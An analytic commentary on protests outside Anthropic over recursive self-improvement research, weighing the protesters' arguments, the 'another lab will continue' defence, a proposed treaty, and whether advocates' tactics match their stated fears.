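Anthropic and the protesters at its door agree that this research could be dangerous but disagree about whether the company can do it safely. Quoting the company's warnings doesn't answer its claim to be taking precautions. Protesters would need evidence about the precautions to do that, and much of it is inside the company.

According to Tom's Hardware, people who defend recursive self-improvement also argue that if one laboratory or country stops, another will continue, perhaps one with a worse record on human rights. Callender proposes a treaty in response. The defenders' argument weakens the case for forcing a single company to stop, but not the case for asking for a warning label or a law that covers every company.

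Krueger himself doubts that protests will persuade Anthropic's staff, some of whom he thinks have "really drunk the Kool-Aid". If he is right, protesters mainly need to persuade the public and legislators, and they have little to gain from delaying engineers on their way to work.

In December, Pho described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe, and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of happening, might still picket rather than join a blockade because she doubts a blockade would change the odds and worries about harming the wrong people. The gap therefore doesn't prove that advocates disbelieve their own warnings, though critics could take it as a sign that they do.
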